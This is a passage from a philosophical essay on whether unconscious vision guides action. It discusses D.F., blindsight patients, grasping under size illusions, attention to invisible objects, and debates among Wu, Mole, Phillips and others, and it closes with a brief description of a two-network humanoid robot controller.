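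Mole's other objection relies on the embodied demonstratives that he also attributes to D.F. He suggests that people may consciously see both sizes but not notice the conflict because they think of one of them only through the shape of their hand. Wu replies that the lights went out as the hand began to move, so the visual representation that guided the grip was in place before the hand had taken a shape on which such a demonstrative could depend.

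This argument works against a demonstrative that requires an actual gesture. It is weaker if preparing to grasp is enough, and D.F. could name shapes better than chance before her hand moved. Wu replies that her above-chance performance might come from imagining the movement or from signals involved in preparing it, in which case the experience would not be visual. That is possible, but neither he nor Mole has direct evidence of what such preparation feels like.

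Wu also adapts the argument to D.F. If the state that guided her grip were conscious, a block would look to her as if it both had and lacked a definite width.

### If grip and perception share one size signal

If Kopiske and colleagues are right, the size that guides the grip changes with the illusion as much as the size people report. Then *x* and *y* are the same, so steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true and Wu cannot derive a contradiction. The 1998 results would then reflect little more than the different ways a grip and a manual estimate express one perceived size.

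The Minimal Thesis could still be true. One early, unconscious signal could feed both the grip and the experience, and an illusion that distorted that signal would affect both equally. Smeets and colleagues propose something close to this, that the Ebbinghaus illusion arises at an early stage of vision, common to size and position. An equal effect therefore removes this reason for thinking that something other than conscious experience guides the hand, but it does not prove that conscious experience does.

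Wu's argument does not require the grip to resist the illusion completely, although he presents step 1 as if it did. If the illusion changes the grip by one millimetre and the apparent size by two, *x* still differs from *y* on at least some trials. Whether the two really differ depends on which measure of perception one trusts, and in the 1998 data the difference ranges from small to very large. The newer two-display experiment supports Wu more clearly, provided that its unequal gaps did not hide an effect on the grip.

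He could also move the argument to the Ponzo or diagonal illusion, where the evidence that grips differ from size reports is more convincing. But on one proposal, the fingers follow positions. If a person consciously sees a bar's ends in the right places and also sees the bar as too long, the state that guides her fingers can be conscious without representing a second size. Her experience would then contain a length that is inconsistent with the positions of the bar's ends. People's judgements in the pencil-and-paper experiment were inconsistent in this way, so step 8, which depends on people noticing such a conflict, looks doubtful for these illusions.

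Wu's argument would be stronger if an illusion changed both an object's apparent size and the apparent positions of its edges without affecting the grip. The Ebbinghaus illusion changes both, so his argument depends on whether the grip remains unaffected when two displays are shown side by side.

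## Attention to unseen places and objects

Grip size, wrist angle and mid-reach corrections all concern how a person carries out a movement. Attention experiments test selection more directly, because researchers can keep people from seeing an item and then measure whether attention still favours it.

The usual method is spatial cueing, which the psychologist Michael Posner described in 1980. People keep their eyes on the centre of a screen and respond as fast as they can to a target that may appear in either of two places. Shortly before it appears, a cue such as an arrow indicates the likelier place. People respond faster when the target appears there than in the other place, although their eyes have not moved. Researchers use the difference between the two reaction times to measure how far attention shifted to the cued place.

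### Cues in the blind field

In *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999), Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz adapted this task for G.Y., the blindsight patient. They put the targets in his blind field and cued him either with a symbol he could see, such as an arrow at the centre of the screen, or with a cue in the blind field itself. Both kinds of cue helped him respond to targets at the place they indicated, though he remained unaware of the targets. A cue in the blind field could also direct his attention to a place some distance from the cue, whether or not it gave him a non-visual feeling that something had appeared.

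A flash automatically attracts attention to its own location. A person has to learn to treat a flash in one place as a sign that a target will appear in another, and G.Y. apparently learned this from cues he did not see. His control was limited, though. In one of these experiments the target appeared away from the cue 68.75 per cent of the time, according to *Exogenous attention to unseen objects?*, a later paper from the same laboratory. For hundreds of trials his attention still went to the cue's location.

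Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004), in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, then asked G.Y. to judge the orientation of a target instead of just detecting it. He answered faster when a cue had directed him to the target's location. His accuracy did not fall, so the gain in speed did not come from being less careful.

The claim that G.Y. was unaware of the targets rests on his reports. If Phillips is right that blindsight is faint conscious vision, G.Y. may have been dimly aware of them. He is also a single patient, and there is evidence that his cortex has reorganised substantially.

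Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, ran a similar test on two macaques after removing V1 in the left hemisphere. On 80 per cent of trials, an arrow at the centre of the screen pointed to the side where a spot of light would appear, and the monkeys earned juice by looking at the spot. Both moved their eyes sooner when the arrow had pointed the right way, even if the spot was in the affected half of the visual field. One monkey also found fainter spots there, as the contrast it needed to be right 62.5 per cent of the time fell from 0.63 to 0.58. In earlier tests, when these monkeys had to signal whether such a spot was present, they had behaved as if unaware of it. This is weaker evidence of unawareness than a person's denial of seeing the spot, and a high response criterion could also explain it.

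Attention can also affect the brain's response to unseen things without helping the patient act on them. Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients*, recorded brain activity in five patients while striped patches flickered on both sides of a screen, at different rates so that the responses to the two could be separated. The response to the patch in the blind field was stronger when the patients attended to that side. Yet they reported no sensation there and never pressed the key when that patch changed its tilt.

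### Attending to a place or to a thing

Mole argued in 2008 that G.Y. did not show attention without consciousness. He was defending the claim, as he states it in *Attention to Unseen Objects* (2014), that a person who attends to a thing is conscious of it. G.Y. was not conscious of the targets, but perhaps he attended only to the part of space where they appeared. According to Smithies, in *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness* (2011), Mole also thought that patients are minimally conscious of that space, as people are of the space around their heads. If both points are right, G.Y. did not attend to anything without being conscious of it.

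Mole illustrates the distinction with the blind spot, the small gap in each eye's vision where the optic nerve leaves the retina. A person can attend to the region in this gap without attending to a mark that lies wholly inside it. Smithies points out that no information from such a mark reaches the brain, whereas G.Y.'s attention to a place improved his processing of the thing there. Kentridge similarly replies that attention selects by location but benefits the object.

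What G.Y. can detect gives some support to Mole's reading. According to *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Azzopardi and Hock found in 2011 that he detects motion in his blind field only as a changing pattern of light, not as a change in the position or shape of an object. If his blind field contains no objects for him, he may have only places to attend to. But the finding covers only motion, and in other experiments he judged the tilt of still targets.

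Researchers can distinguish attention to places from attention to objects using an experiment that Robert Egly, Jon Driver and Robert Rafal (1994) ran on healthy people. Participants saw two parallel rectangles, and one end of one rectangle changed colour for a tenth of a second as a cue. A target could then appear at that end, at the other end of the same rectangle, or at the near end of the other rectangle. The last two places were equally far from the cue, but people responded faster when the target was in the cued rectangle, an effect called the same-object advantage. If attention had simply spread outwards from the cue, the two places would have benefited equally.

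### Rectangles that nobody sees

In *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness* (2013), Norman, Heywood and Kentridge repeated this experiment with rectangles that people could not see. They filled a screen with a grid of small striped patches. In two rectangular blocks, the stripes ran at right angles to the rest. Every 30 milliseconds, all the patches switched between vertical and horizontal. The stripes in the rectangles always differed in direction from those around them, but people saw only a flickering grid.

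A white disc flashed as a cue in a gap at one end of a rectangle. A red or green disc then appeared in the same gap, at the other end of that rectangle, or at an equal distance in the other rectangle. The ten participants pressed a button to report its colour. They responded 5.9 milliseconds faster when the coloured disc appeared at the uncued end of the cued rectangle than when it appeared in the other rectangle. They were about 98 per cent accurate in all three positions. The advantage is small, but Norman and colleagues say that visible rectangles often produce effects of this size.

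When asked what they had noticed about the background, most participants mentioned flickering crosses or lines, and nobody described anything like the rectangles. The experimenters then slowed the flicker to reveal the rectangles and tested everyone at the original speed. The rectangles were present on half the trials, and participants said whether they were there and how confident they were. Their average sensitivity was 0.01, where 0 means no ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. This is stronger evidence of unawareness than G.Y.'s denials, because these participants, unlike G.Y., could not pick the right answer.

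People who could not detect the rectangles might still have had some impression of whether the two discs belonged together, so the laboratory asked 20 other people to judge whether the cue and the coloured disc had fallen in the same rectangle. They could not tell, but they too responded faster when both were in the same rectangle.

Another weakness of the design was that the coloured disc landed in the cued rectangle three times as often as in the other, because it often appeared exactly where the cue had been. Participants might have learned this without noticing and come to favour that rectangle. *Exogenous attention to unseen objects?* describes a version in which the disc was equally likely to appear in any of four places, so the cue did not predict its location, and the advantage remained. The table gives mean reaction times in milliseconds.

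| Place of the coloured disc | 2013 experiment (10 people) | Cue predicts nothing (19 people) | "Same rectangle?" test (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place as the cue | 456.7 | 414.1 | 421.5 |
| Elsewhere in the cued rectangle | 482.9 | 426.5 | 440.1 |
| Other rectangle, equally far from the cue | 488.8 | 432.7 | 446.9 |
| Other rectangle, diagonally opposite | not used | 433.0 | not used |
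| Same-object advantage | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The evidence that nobody saw the rectangles is slightly weaker in the version with the unpredictive cue, where average sensitivity was 0.05 (p = 0.082). Only a positive value would show that people saw them, so a one-sided test would be reasonable, and its p-value would have fallen just below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Still, a sensitivity of 0.05 means about 51 right answers in 100, where guessing gives 50, and people with higher sensitivity did not show a larger advantage. The published average sensitivity, t value and p-value for the "same rectangle?" test are also identical to those for the 2013 detection test, which had half as many people and asked a different question. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

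Norman and colleagues leave open the possibility that the advantage comes from attention spreading over space and stopping at the rectangle's edges, rather than from attention to the rectangle as an object. In response, the follow-up paper cites an experiment by Marnix Naber and colleagues (2011), whose display looked sometimes like a single object and sometimes like separate parts, although nothing on the screen changed. People showed the object advantage only when they perceived a single object, which suggests that it depends on more than edges. But this also makes the advantage for invisible rectangles harder to explain, since the advantage in Naber's experiment depended on what people consciously saw.

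### Other ways of hiding things

In *Object-based attention occurs regardless of object awareness*, Chou and Yeh (2012) had already tested hidden rectangles with a different technique, continuous flash suppression. In this technique, a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye stops people from seeing what is in front of the other. They too concluded that the effect does not depend on seeing the objects.

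Results for attention to places are less consistent. In 2006, Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten used the same suppression technique and found that attention to a feature changed the processing of unseen stimuli, but they found no such effect of attention to a location. In 2008, Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood did find an effect of attention to a location in *Attended but unseen*, using rings to hide coloured discs shown just before them.

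Other researchers have asked whether attention captured by a flash is more closely tied to awareness than attention people direct at will. Ana Chica, Paolo Bartolomeo and colleagues found in 2012 that both kinds sped up responses, but only captured attention reliably changed what people reported seeing. The experiment with invisible rectangles shows that a flash can also capture attention to an object people don't see, since the flash was unpredictive and gave them no reason to attend to either rectangle. In *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020) varied a target's visibility separately from how strongly its colour attracted attention, and concluded that awareness and captured attention are independent.

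The most recent result concerns a feature of the display rather than an unseen object. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026) reports three experiments in which people responded faster to a target when it appeared to the same eye as a cue shown a tenth of a second earlier, although they did not know which eye had received the cue or the target.

### Who has to give something up

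Mole changed his mind because of the invisible rectangles, and now thinks that people can attend to a thing without being conscious of it. He holds that the cue drew attention to a region bounded by the unseen rectangle, and that it makes no sense to deny that people attended to the rectangle.

Attention to unseen objects conflicts with theories that treat attention as a kind of consciousness. The philosopher Declan Smithies holds that attention makes information fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action, and that only conscious information is accessible in this way. Mole objects that people attended to the unseen rectangles without having such access to them, since a belief that the rectangles were there would have been a guess.

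But Smithies had an answer available before the experiment. He distinguishes information that merely influences behaviour from information a person can treat as a reason. When a blindsight patient turns his wrist to fit a slot and says he is moving at random, the slot's angle influences his movement but gives him no reason for it. Smithies can say the same of the rectangles, which influenced the speed of a response as an unconscious counterpart of attention might. He admits that this reply risks being a quarrel over a word, and relies on rational access to make the difference real. The reply is consistent, but it means that a standard laboratory measure of attention sometimes measures something else.

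Sebastian Watzl holds that attention organises the stream of consciousness into centre and periphery. The rectangles were not in that stream, so Mole concludes that the theory cannot explain attention to them. Watzl could reply that people attended to the visible discs and the gaps around them, and that the rectangles affected which gaps became central without being attended to themselves. That reply is a version of the proposal that attention spreads over space and stops at an edge, a proposal that Norman's group did not try to rule out.

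Jesse Prinz instead explains consciousness by attention. He identifies attention with the processes that allow information to enter working memory, the short-term store that people use for thinking and reporting. Mole sees no sign that information about the rectangles entered any memory. This problem is less serious, because Prinz can keep his account of consciousness and give up the word "attention", as he has said he might. He could also reply that a process can make information available to memory even if the next switch of the stripes erases it before memory stores it.

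Mole thinks the result suits theories that tie attention to agency, including Wu's and his own. On Mole's theory, a person does something attentively when her understanding of it guides her and none of the mental resources she could use for it are occupied with something irrelevant. He argues that such theories also explain how a football team can literally pay more attention to defence in the first half without having experiences. Wu's and Mole's theories both permit unconscious attention, but neither obviously explains why the rectangles count as attended. The rectangles were irrelevant to the task of naming a disc's colour, and nobody was trying to do anything with them.

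### Does the unseen thing guide the action?

Participants in the rectangle experiments acted on a disc they could see, and its colour alone determined which button they should press. The unseen rectangle made the press about six milliseconds faster or slower. Influencing the speed of a response is not enough for something to be selected for action, since otherwise a dim room that slowed everyone's responses would count as selected too.

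Even if people attended to the rectangles, it doesn't follow that they selected them for action, since Wu now defends only the claim that selecting something for action implies attending to it. Anyone who also thinks that attention implies selection for action must either find an action that the rectangles guided or deny that people attended to them.

The experiment with hidden discs comes closer. On the crucial trials, a red and a green disc appeared briefly above and below the centre of the screen, and a ring then hid each of them. Both rings had the same colour, which the four participants had to report. An arrow had pointed to one of the two places. Participants answered faster when the hidden disc in that place matched the rings, so the arrow determined which unseen disc had more influence. When the experimenters later slowed the sequence down, the participants were astonished to learn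 that there had been discs. Each participant also completed a further 1,400 trials, judging which of two sequences contained discs, and none did better than chance.

Here the colour of one of the two unseen items had more effect on the response than the colour of the other. But the participants were following an arrow to a place where they expected a ring, so Mole's old objection applies to what they attended to. The visible rings also determined the correct answer, and participants made errors on fewer than 2 per cent of trials on average, so the unseen disc only slightly influenced a decision that the rings settled.

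In G.Y.'s judgements of tilt, unlike in this experiment, the target he did not report determined his answer. The monkeys' eye movements also went to the spot itself. But in these tasks the cue distinguished between places where a single target might appear, and no second target competed with it. An experiment could combine the two designs by showing G.Y. two tilted targets in his blind field, cueing one of them, and asking for its tilt. If his answers followed the cued target and he reported neither, he would have selected one unseen item over another to guide what he did.

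## Whether these actions are guided by unconscious seeing

Even if G.Y. answered correctly about the cued target and denied seeing it, it would take a further inference to conclude that he saw it unconsciously. Researchers have drawn the same inference from D.F.'s card-posting, from grasps in the blind field and from corrections to unnoticed target jumps. In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* (2020), Wu reconstructs it roughly like this:

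1. A person reliably uses vision to guide her behaviour towards something.
2. She denies seeing it.
3. Her behaviour is good evidence that she sees it.
4. Her denial is good evidence that she does not.
5. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that she sees it unconsciously.

Researchers can check a patient's behaviour by counting correct responses, but they cannot check her denial of seeing in a comparable way. After brain damage, neuropsychologists test language, attention and memory instead of assuming that these are intact, but they have no test of whether a patient can still judge her own experience accurately.

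Wu himself relied on such judgements in his 2013 argument for the Minimal Thesis, where he assumed that people under a size illusion would notice if a disc looked to them to have two sizes. He now thinks this assumption was wrong, and that neither D.F. nor blindsight shows that the vision guiding the hand is unconscious.

### What a denial of seeing is about

Someone who searches a cluttered table for her keys can conclude that the keys are not there, and also that she does not see them. Wu follows the philosopher Gareth Evans in thinking that she reaches both judgements in the same way, by looking at the table. Other philosophers think that people turn a kind of inner attention on the experience itself. On either view, Wu argues, attention must link the experience to the judgement, because a judgement without that link would be a guess. He then combines this point with the two-visual-systems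 hypothesis:

1. A person's judgement about a visual state is evidence about that state only if information from the state reaches the judgement.
2. On the hypothesis, vision informs judgement through the ventral stream, while the dorsal stream only guides movement.
3. So people's judgements about their own visual experience carry information about ventral processing and none about the dorsal state that guides the hand.
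4. So a person's denial that she sees something is no evidence that the dorsal state is unconscious.

On this account, D.F. is right that she does not see the slot's angle, because her damaged ventral stream cannot compute it. But her remark is not evidence about her dorsal stream, which she is in no position to report on. Wu makes the same argument about blindsight. Damage to V1 deprives the ventral stream of its normal input, so patients truthfully say that they see nothing, but their reports leave open whether the dorsal vision that guides their hands is conscious.

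The argument depends on a strict separation between the streams, and some evidence that Wu himself cites counts against that separation. Dwight Kravitz and colleagues (2011) divide the dorsal stream into three routes. The first runs to the prefrontal cortex and serves spatial working memory and eye movements, the second to the premotor cortex and guides movements, and the third to the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Only the premotor route clearly fits Milner and Goodale's description of vision for action. In macaques, electrically stimulating an area towards the back of the parietal lobe also activated ventral areas, and inactivating it affected the animals' judgements of depth.

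Wu replies that these findings may shrink the unconscious part of the dorsal stream but leave the premotor route unchanged. The findings also create a difficulty for him, because if dorsal signals can reach judgement, a person's denial of seeing is again some evidence about those signals. The difficulty is greatest in blindsight, where G.Y. could say on almost every trial which of two intervals contained a disc, so the signal he used was available to his judgement. Wu could respond that pointing and grasping use a different signal from the one behind such answers, but nobody has shown this.

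His objection is harder to escape in D.F.'s case, because her estimates of a block's width carried no information about the width that guided her grip. What she could report may not have been fully separate from what guided her hand, though, since she named shapes better than chance when she was about to reach for them. The objection also applies to experiments on size illusions, if the hand really does use a size that people cannot report.

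### Experience that nobody could report

Critics can object that Wu keeps conscious dorsal vision possible only by making it untestable. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett made this objection to the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks that people may experience more than they can access for thought and report. If an experience were cut off from every process that could reveal it, nobody would have grounds for believing in it, including the person who had it. Some critics compare Block's view to the belief that a refrigerator light stays on when the door is shut, which one might form because the light is on whenever one looks.

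Wu answers that the critics' position is equally untestable. They hold that a state is conscious only if the person can access it. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the access and then check that the experience had gone, but removing the access also removes the means of checking. People know that a refrigerator light goes off when the door closes because they built the refrigerator, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of how the brain produces experience.

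This answer shows that the link between consciousness and report is not an experimental finding, but it gives no reason to think that D.F. experiences the angle of the slot. Wu goes further and suggests that consciousness may require a broader kind of access than the one Block defined. For Block, a state is accessible if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Wu proposes that it may be enough for a state to be available for intentional behaviour of any kind, whether or not the agent can form a thought about it. He adds the principle that any visual state which guides an intentional action is conscious. This would allow for conscious vision in animals that act intentionally but have no concepts.

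D.F. posts the card intentionally, so on this principle the state that guides her wrist is conscious. The principle also changes the account of what unifies a person's experiences. Wu now suggests that two conscious states may be unified because the person can act on both, even if she cannot report both. For example, she may recognise a glass as the one she wants and shape her hand to fit it.

If the principle is true, selection for action in intentional behaviour always involves awareness, and the argument from cases like D.F.'s fails. Wu does not claim that it is true, only that philosophers should take it seriously. Wu suggests that researchers might identify an unconscious visual state by finding its neural signature in someone who cannot use it for introspection or for any intentional action. A state that guides an intentional grasp could never meet that description, so the principle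 has the weakness that no experiment on guided action could count against it.

D.F.'s grip therefore remains good evidence that a width she cannot report guides her hand. Her behaviour cannot settle whether she perceives that width unconsciously, because the answer depends on what kind of access consciousness requires. Someone who thinks that people must be able, at least in principle, to report their experiences can still count her as a case of unconscious guidance, but this conclusion relies on a theory of consciousness as well as on the data.

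### How strong a signal must be before people report it

Even if people's denials of seeing do bear on the states that guide their actions, those denials may understate what people experience. Phillips argues that blindsight patients underreport what they see because they set a high response criterion, and in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (2018) applies the same general point to healthy people.

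One of his examples is an experiment by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, in which people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On one trial an unexpected item appeared where they were looking, and only 20 to 40 per cent reported it when asked afterwards. When the item was a word, it could still affect how people later completed word fragments. Many researchers concluded that people had perceived the word unconsciously. But Mack and Rock had asked people whether they saw anything that had not been there on earlier trials. Someone who saw the item but was unsure whether it was new, or thought it irrelevant, could have answered no.

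In 2015 Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to measure awareness in a way that avoids the criterion. Each trial had two intervals. One contained a tilted patch of stripes, shown between patterns that made it hard to see, and the other contained only the patterns. For both intervals, people said whether the patch tilted left or right, and then they chose which of their two answers to bet on for an extra point. If people could perceive the tilt unconsciously, they should have judged the tilt of some faint patches better than chance without being able to bet sensibly. Peters and Lau found no such patches, because whenever people could judge the tilt, they could also bet well. The results were much the same when people chose the interval that looked more visible instead of betting.

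Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, agrees with Peters and Lau's conclusion but doubts that their experiment adds much to the case for it. The betting was supposed to measure people's confidence in their answers. In the interval without a patch, neither answer was really correct, so Peters and Lau counted half of the answers as correct. Both intervals could therefore contain a "correct" answer. People could also have bet well just by noticing which interval contained the patch. Earlier experiments had found that detecting a faint pattern and identifying it go together, and Phillips thinks this one probably repeats that result.

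Phillips relies on the range of experiments in which one signal accounts for performance. When researchers remove the effect of the criterion, the same information seems to support forced choices, detection and ratings of visibility. The simplest explanation is a single conscious signal, so he treats this as the default hypothesis, which people who believe in unconscious perception have to disprove.

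Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos, whom Phillips is answering, think the burden of proof lies with those who doubt unconscious perception. They propose that in Peters and Lau's experiment unconscious perception gave people a hunch that something had appeared, and that people bet on the hunch and sometimes mistook it for seeing. They add that ordinary people already accept unconscious perception, citing a survey about an injured patient who becomes absorbed in a film and later reports having been unaware of any pain. Ninety per cent of respondents chose to say that the patient still had the pain but was not feeling it, rather than that there was no pain. Phillips replies that the survey left out a third possibility, that the patient felt the pain and did not mind it or remember it.

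Phillips explains hunches better, since his account needs fewer steps and a high criterion explains why people are reluctant to say "I saw it". But simplicity favours a single signal without showing that the signal is conscious whenever it can guide a choice. A perceptual criterion of the kind Michel and Lau propose would let people guess correctly from a signal too weak for them to experience. Phillips accepted in 2018 that signal detection theory does not settle whether people experience a signal that falls below their criterion. Peters and Lau's result makes it less likely that people can guess correctly about briefly flashed striped patches without experiencing them, but their participants judged the patches and did not reach for them.

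The criterion matters most where researchers simply asked people what they saw, as when C.B. denied being aware of the obstacle and when people denied noticing that their target had jumped during an eye movement. Whitwell's group acknowledge that even S.J., whose grip followed the width of objects in her blind field, might have detected them better than chance if they had given her a forced choice.

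D.F.'s width estimates are much less open to this criticism, because she had to show a width on every trial. Phillips explains her performance in other ways. He cites Schenk's proposal that she learned from touch, but later experiments with constant touch count against it. For the slot, he cites a 2011 study by Constanze Hesse, Volker Franz and Schenk, who suggested that she might avoid the slot's edges as obstacles without perceiving its angle. If so, the positions of the edges guide her, but it remains unexplained why she could not use those positions to show the angle with the card.

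### Whether the seeing is the person's own

The invisible rectangles also avoid the problem of the criterion, because people could not detect them even when they had to choose. Phillips raises a different problem for such cases, the problem of attribution. Perceiving is something a person does, not something that happens in a part of her brain. Some stimuli that people do not consciously perceive widen their pupils, which makes other things easier to see, but it would be odd to infer that the person had perceived the stimulus. Similarly, a hidden object may speed a person's response without her perceiving it.

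He illustrates it with a pointing experiment by Erin Cressman and colleagues. People reached for the middle of three squares, and on 30 per cent of trials a visible arrow directed them to turn left or right. In each session, four out of five arrows pointed the same way, and people learned to respond faster to that direction. Responses were also faster when a hidden arrow, shown just before the visible one, pointed the same way as it did. But this effect did not depend on which direction people expected. Phillips concludes that the hidden arrow acted on the motor system without passing through the person's own knowledge and intentions.

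He makes the same point about the rectangles, because people could not use them to choose a response, and about vision for action, because the automatic pilot can move the hand even when the person intends to stop. On this view, the person picks the target and the kind of action, and a subsystem does the rest.

Phillips also suggests that a perception is the person's own roughly when they can discriminate the stimulus better than chance. In that case every experiment faces one of his two difficulties. If people can discriminate the stimulus, they may have seen it faintly, and if they cannot, the perception is not theirs. This makes his view too hard to refute, because no result could then count as unconscious perception.

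D.F. also does not fit neatly into either half of the dilemma. She cannot discriminate widths when she estimates them, but she uses them successfully to do something she intends. To exclude her, Phillips has to say that she is not the one guiding her grip when it adjusts. If he is right, she does not select the width for action, and the first premise of the argument for selection without awareness fails, not the second.

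Shepherd and Mylopoulos, in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, offer a less demanding test of what belongs to the person. They take the phrase "central coordinating agency" from Phillips's discussion of Tyler Burge and use it for whatever in an agent plans and controls her behaviour as a whole. They propose that a representation is available to central coordinating agency if the agent can exploit the representation to guide what she does. She can do this if the representation tends to contribute to her control because it responds coherently to her intentions and the other states involved, or because they respond coherently to it. They claim only that this condition is sufficient. The agent need not be able to think or talk about what she represents, and the process can be automatic, like the fast, reflex-like habits that skilled people deliberately train to serve their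 aims.

Shepherd and Mylopoulos use this test to reinterpret the automatic pilot experiment. People told to follow the dot when it jumped did so on 30 per cent of trials, while people told to stop followed it on 9 per cent. Shepherd and Mylopoulos argue that the groups would not differ so much if the correction were independent of intention. They suggest that most people told to stop held back until they were sure of what they saw, while a minority reached quickly and followed the jump. But that group had only six people, so the 9 per cent must be a share of trials, not of people. And the groups differed only in slower movements, in which Phillips thinks conscious vision had time to take over.

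A 2009 experiment by Brendan Cameron and colleagues gives stronger support to the claim that the corrections are the person's own. People told to ignore the dot's jump and carry on to its old position strayed towards the new one on only 7 per cent of trials, compared with 36 per cent for people told to stop when it jumped. What people intend to do with their hand evidently affects how far it follows the target. However, people could see these jumps, so the experiment doesn't show that the corrections are unconscious.

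For a case that is both, Shepherd and Mylopoulos turn to people's mistakes. After an error, people tend to slow down on the next trial, suppress movement and redirect their attention. Shepherd and Mylopoulos argue that these changes generally help the person achieve her goals, so the person herself registers the error. In a 2007 study by Tanja Endrass and colleagues, people had to look away from a circle towards the opposite side of the screen, then say whether they had done so correctly. They failed to report about 60 per cent of their errors, but they corrected 89 per cent of these unreported errors with a second eye movement, compared with 33 per cent of the errors they reported. They rarely said they were unsure. In a later study, muscle recordings showed that people began to press the wrong button and then corrected themselves. About half the time, they were confident that they had made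 no such slip.

These results make it less likely that people had a faint impression they didn't mention, although they might have noticed a slip and forgotten it before they were asked. The results fit the test less well than Shepherd and Mylopoulos suggest. In the eye-movement study, people quickly corrected errors they didn't report, but they slowed down on the next trial only after errors they did report. Correcting an error without that wider adjustment is closer to what one would expect of an automatic pilot.

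Attribution is a serious problem for the rectangles and for the fastest hand corrections. It is a much smaller problem for the blindsight patients who point at a light when asked, because they use whatever they see to do what they intend. But a high criterion for reporting that they saw something could explain their reports more easily than those in the other cases.

### How much of ordinary action conscious vision guides

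Even if some unreported visual states guide the hand, are unconscious and belong to the person, they might guide very little of what people ordinarily do. Most participants in this dispute agree that conscious vision has a role in choosing the target and the kind of action, but they disagree about its role in specifying the movement.

Clark holds that even the general direction of a reach comes from the dorsal stream's representations. Brogaard holds that the dorsal states guiding action are neither accessible to thought nor correlated with consciousness. Briscoe and Schwenkler (2015), in *Conscious Vision in Action*, defend the Control Thesis, that conscious vision sometimes supplies the spatial information that sets a movement's direction, grip and angle. They accept that unconscious vision can do this too, and think it is enough for simple, practised movements. On their view, conscious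 vision should matter more when a movement is unfamiliar, delicate or difficult.

D.F.'s failures are one piece of evidence. Chris Dijkerman and colleagues (1998) asked her to pick up discs by putting her fingers through holes in them. When a disc had three holes of the same colour, her grip did not vary with the distance between the thumb and forefinger holes, although that distance was about twice as large on some discs as on others. Her hand also did not turn to match the tilt of the disc. Healthy people adjusted for both and never put a finger in the wrong hole. The table gives the share of trials on which D.F. put a finger in the wrong hole.

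| Disc | Holes the same colour | Holes different colours |
|---|---|---|
| Two holes | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| Three holes | 55.6% | 33.8% |

Dijkerman's group argued that the task needs the holes' positions relative to one another, which the dorsal stream does not supply. Briscoe and Schwenkler reply that this might explain why she chose the wrong holes but not why she opened her hand by the wrong amount. Representing where each hole is relative to the finger that will enter it should be enough to space the fingers correctly. They think she failed because the task is awkward enough to need conscious monitoring, as Dijkerman's group say it seems to be even for healthy people.

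D.F.'s trouble with the discs is good evidence that the ventral stream helps to specify difficult movements. It is weaker evidence that conscious experience does so, because some ventral processing is unconscious. Testing the role of experience would require impairing healthy people's experience of the holes without otherwise reducing the information in the ventral stream, which would be hard.

Illusions also provide evidence about which movements conscious vision might influence. According to Briscoe and Schwenkler, actions tend to resist illusions only when the movement is fast and well practised and the person looks with both eyes and uses her right hand. Claudia Gonzalez and colleagues found that the Ponzo illusion changed people's grip when they used an awkward, unfamiliar grasp but not when they used a normal one. They also found that illusions affected grasps with the left hand, even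 in left-handed people.

Briscoe and Schwenkler take such effects as signs that conscious vision is contributing. As with the Ebbinghaus illusion, though, an early unconscious signal that feeds both the hand's movement and conscious experience could produce the same effects. Much everyday action also meets the conditions under which their own account leaves most room for unconscious guidance. For example, a right-handed person picking up her usual cup makes a fast, practised movement with both eyes open.

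Many patients with optic ataxia see objects well but miss them when they reach, which might seem to show that conscious vision cannot guide the hand. Briscoe and Schwenkler answer that information about where an object lies is useless without information about where the hand is. In a 2007 study, patients with the disorder made errors when they pointed in the dark at their affected hand with their healthy one, and vice versa. They may miss objects partly because they misjudge where the hand is.

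Schenk and McIntosh propose that only the fast updating of a movement is purely dorsal. If they are right, and dorsal guidance is the only unconscious kind, then unconscious vision would guide even less of our action. The Minimal Thesis could then be true while the Strong Thesis, that most of the visual states guiding everyday action are unconscious, is false.

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, in *Conscious Control over Action* (2015), asks how surprising unconscious guidance would be. He points out that the dorsal stream adjusts the opening of the hand by as little as a few millimetres, and doubts that people ever felt that conscious vision was making such small adjustments. Clark's claim about the general direction of a reach is more surprising, and Shepherd cites two experiments as evidence against it.

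In the first, people hit a ball towards the point of a Müller-Lyer figure, whose arrowheads sometimes flipped after the hitting movement had begun. The flip changed how fast people hit the ball, in line with the change in apparent length. This suggests that a stream susceptible to the illusion can influence a movement already under way, as it might whenever something unexpected happens during an action.

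The second study followed skilled golfers who putted from five feet until they missed. The time they held their gaze before starting the stroke did not differ between successful and missed putts. During the stroke, they held their gaze for more than 800 milliseconds on successful putts but only 560 on the miss. Shepherd suggests that deliberate, conscious focusing on the ball may have helped control the stroke. But the study measured gaze, and a golfer who was about to miss for some other reason might also have looked up early. To find out whether conscious experience of the ball mattered, an experimenter would have to change how the ball looked to the golfers during the stroke while they kept their eyes on it.

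## Machines that select and act

Milner and Goodale compare the dorsal stream to the robot in a tele-assistance system, in which a human operator selects an object and the robot computes how to reach it. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, the philosopher Tim Bayne uses the comparison to argue that the dorsal stream can do little by itself. Some robot designers now replace the operator with a second, slower part of the machine.

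### Robots with a slow part and a fast part

*LeVERB* (2025) describes a controller for humanoid robots made of two neural networks. The slow network takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces a list of numbers ten times a second. The fast network takes the latest list, the state of the robot's own body and its previous action, and sets the positions of the joints 50 times a second. Each list therefore guides about five joint commands. In simplified notation, the controller is:

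π(action | observation) = ∫ τ(action | z, body state, previous action) · ρ(z | image, instruction) dz

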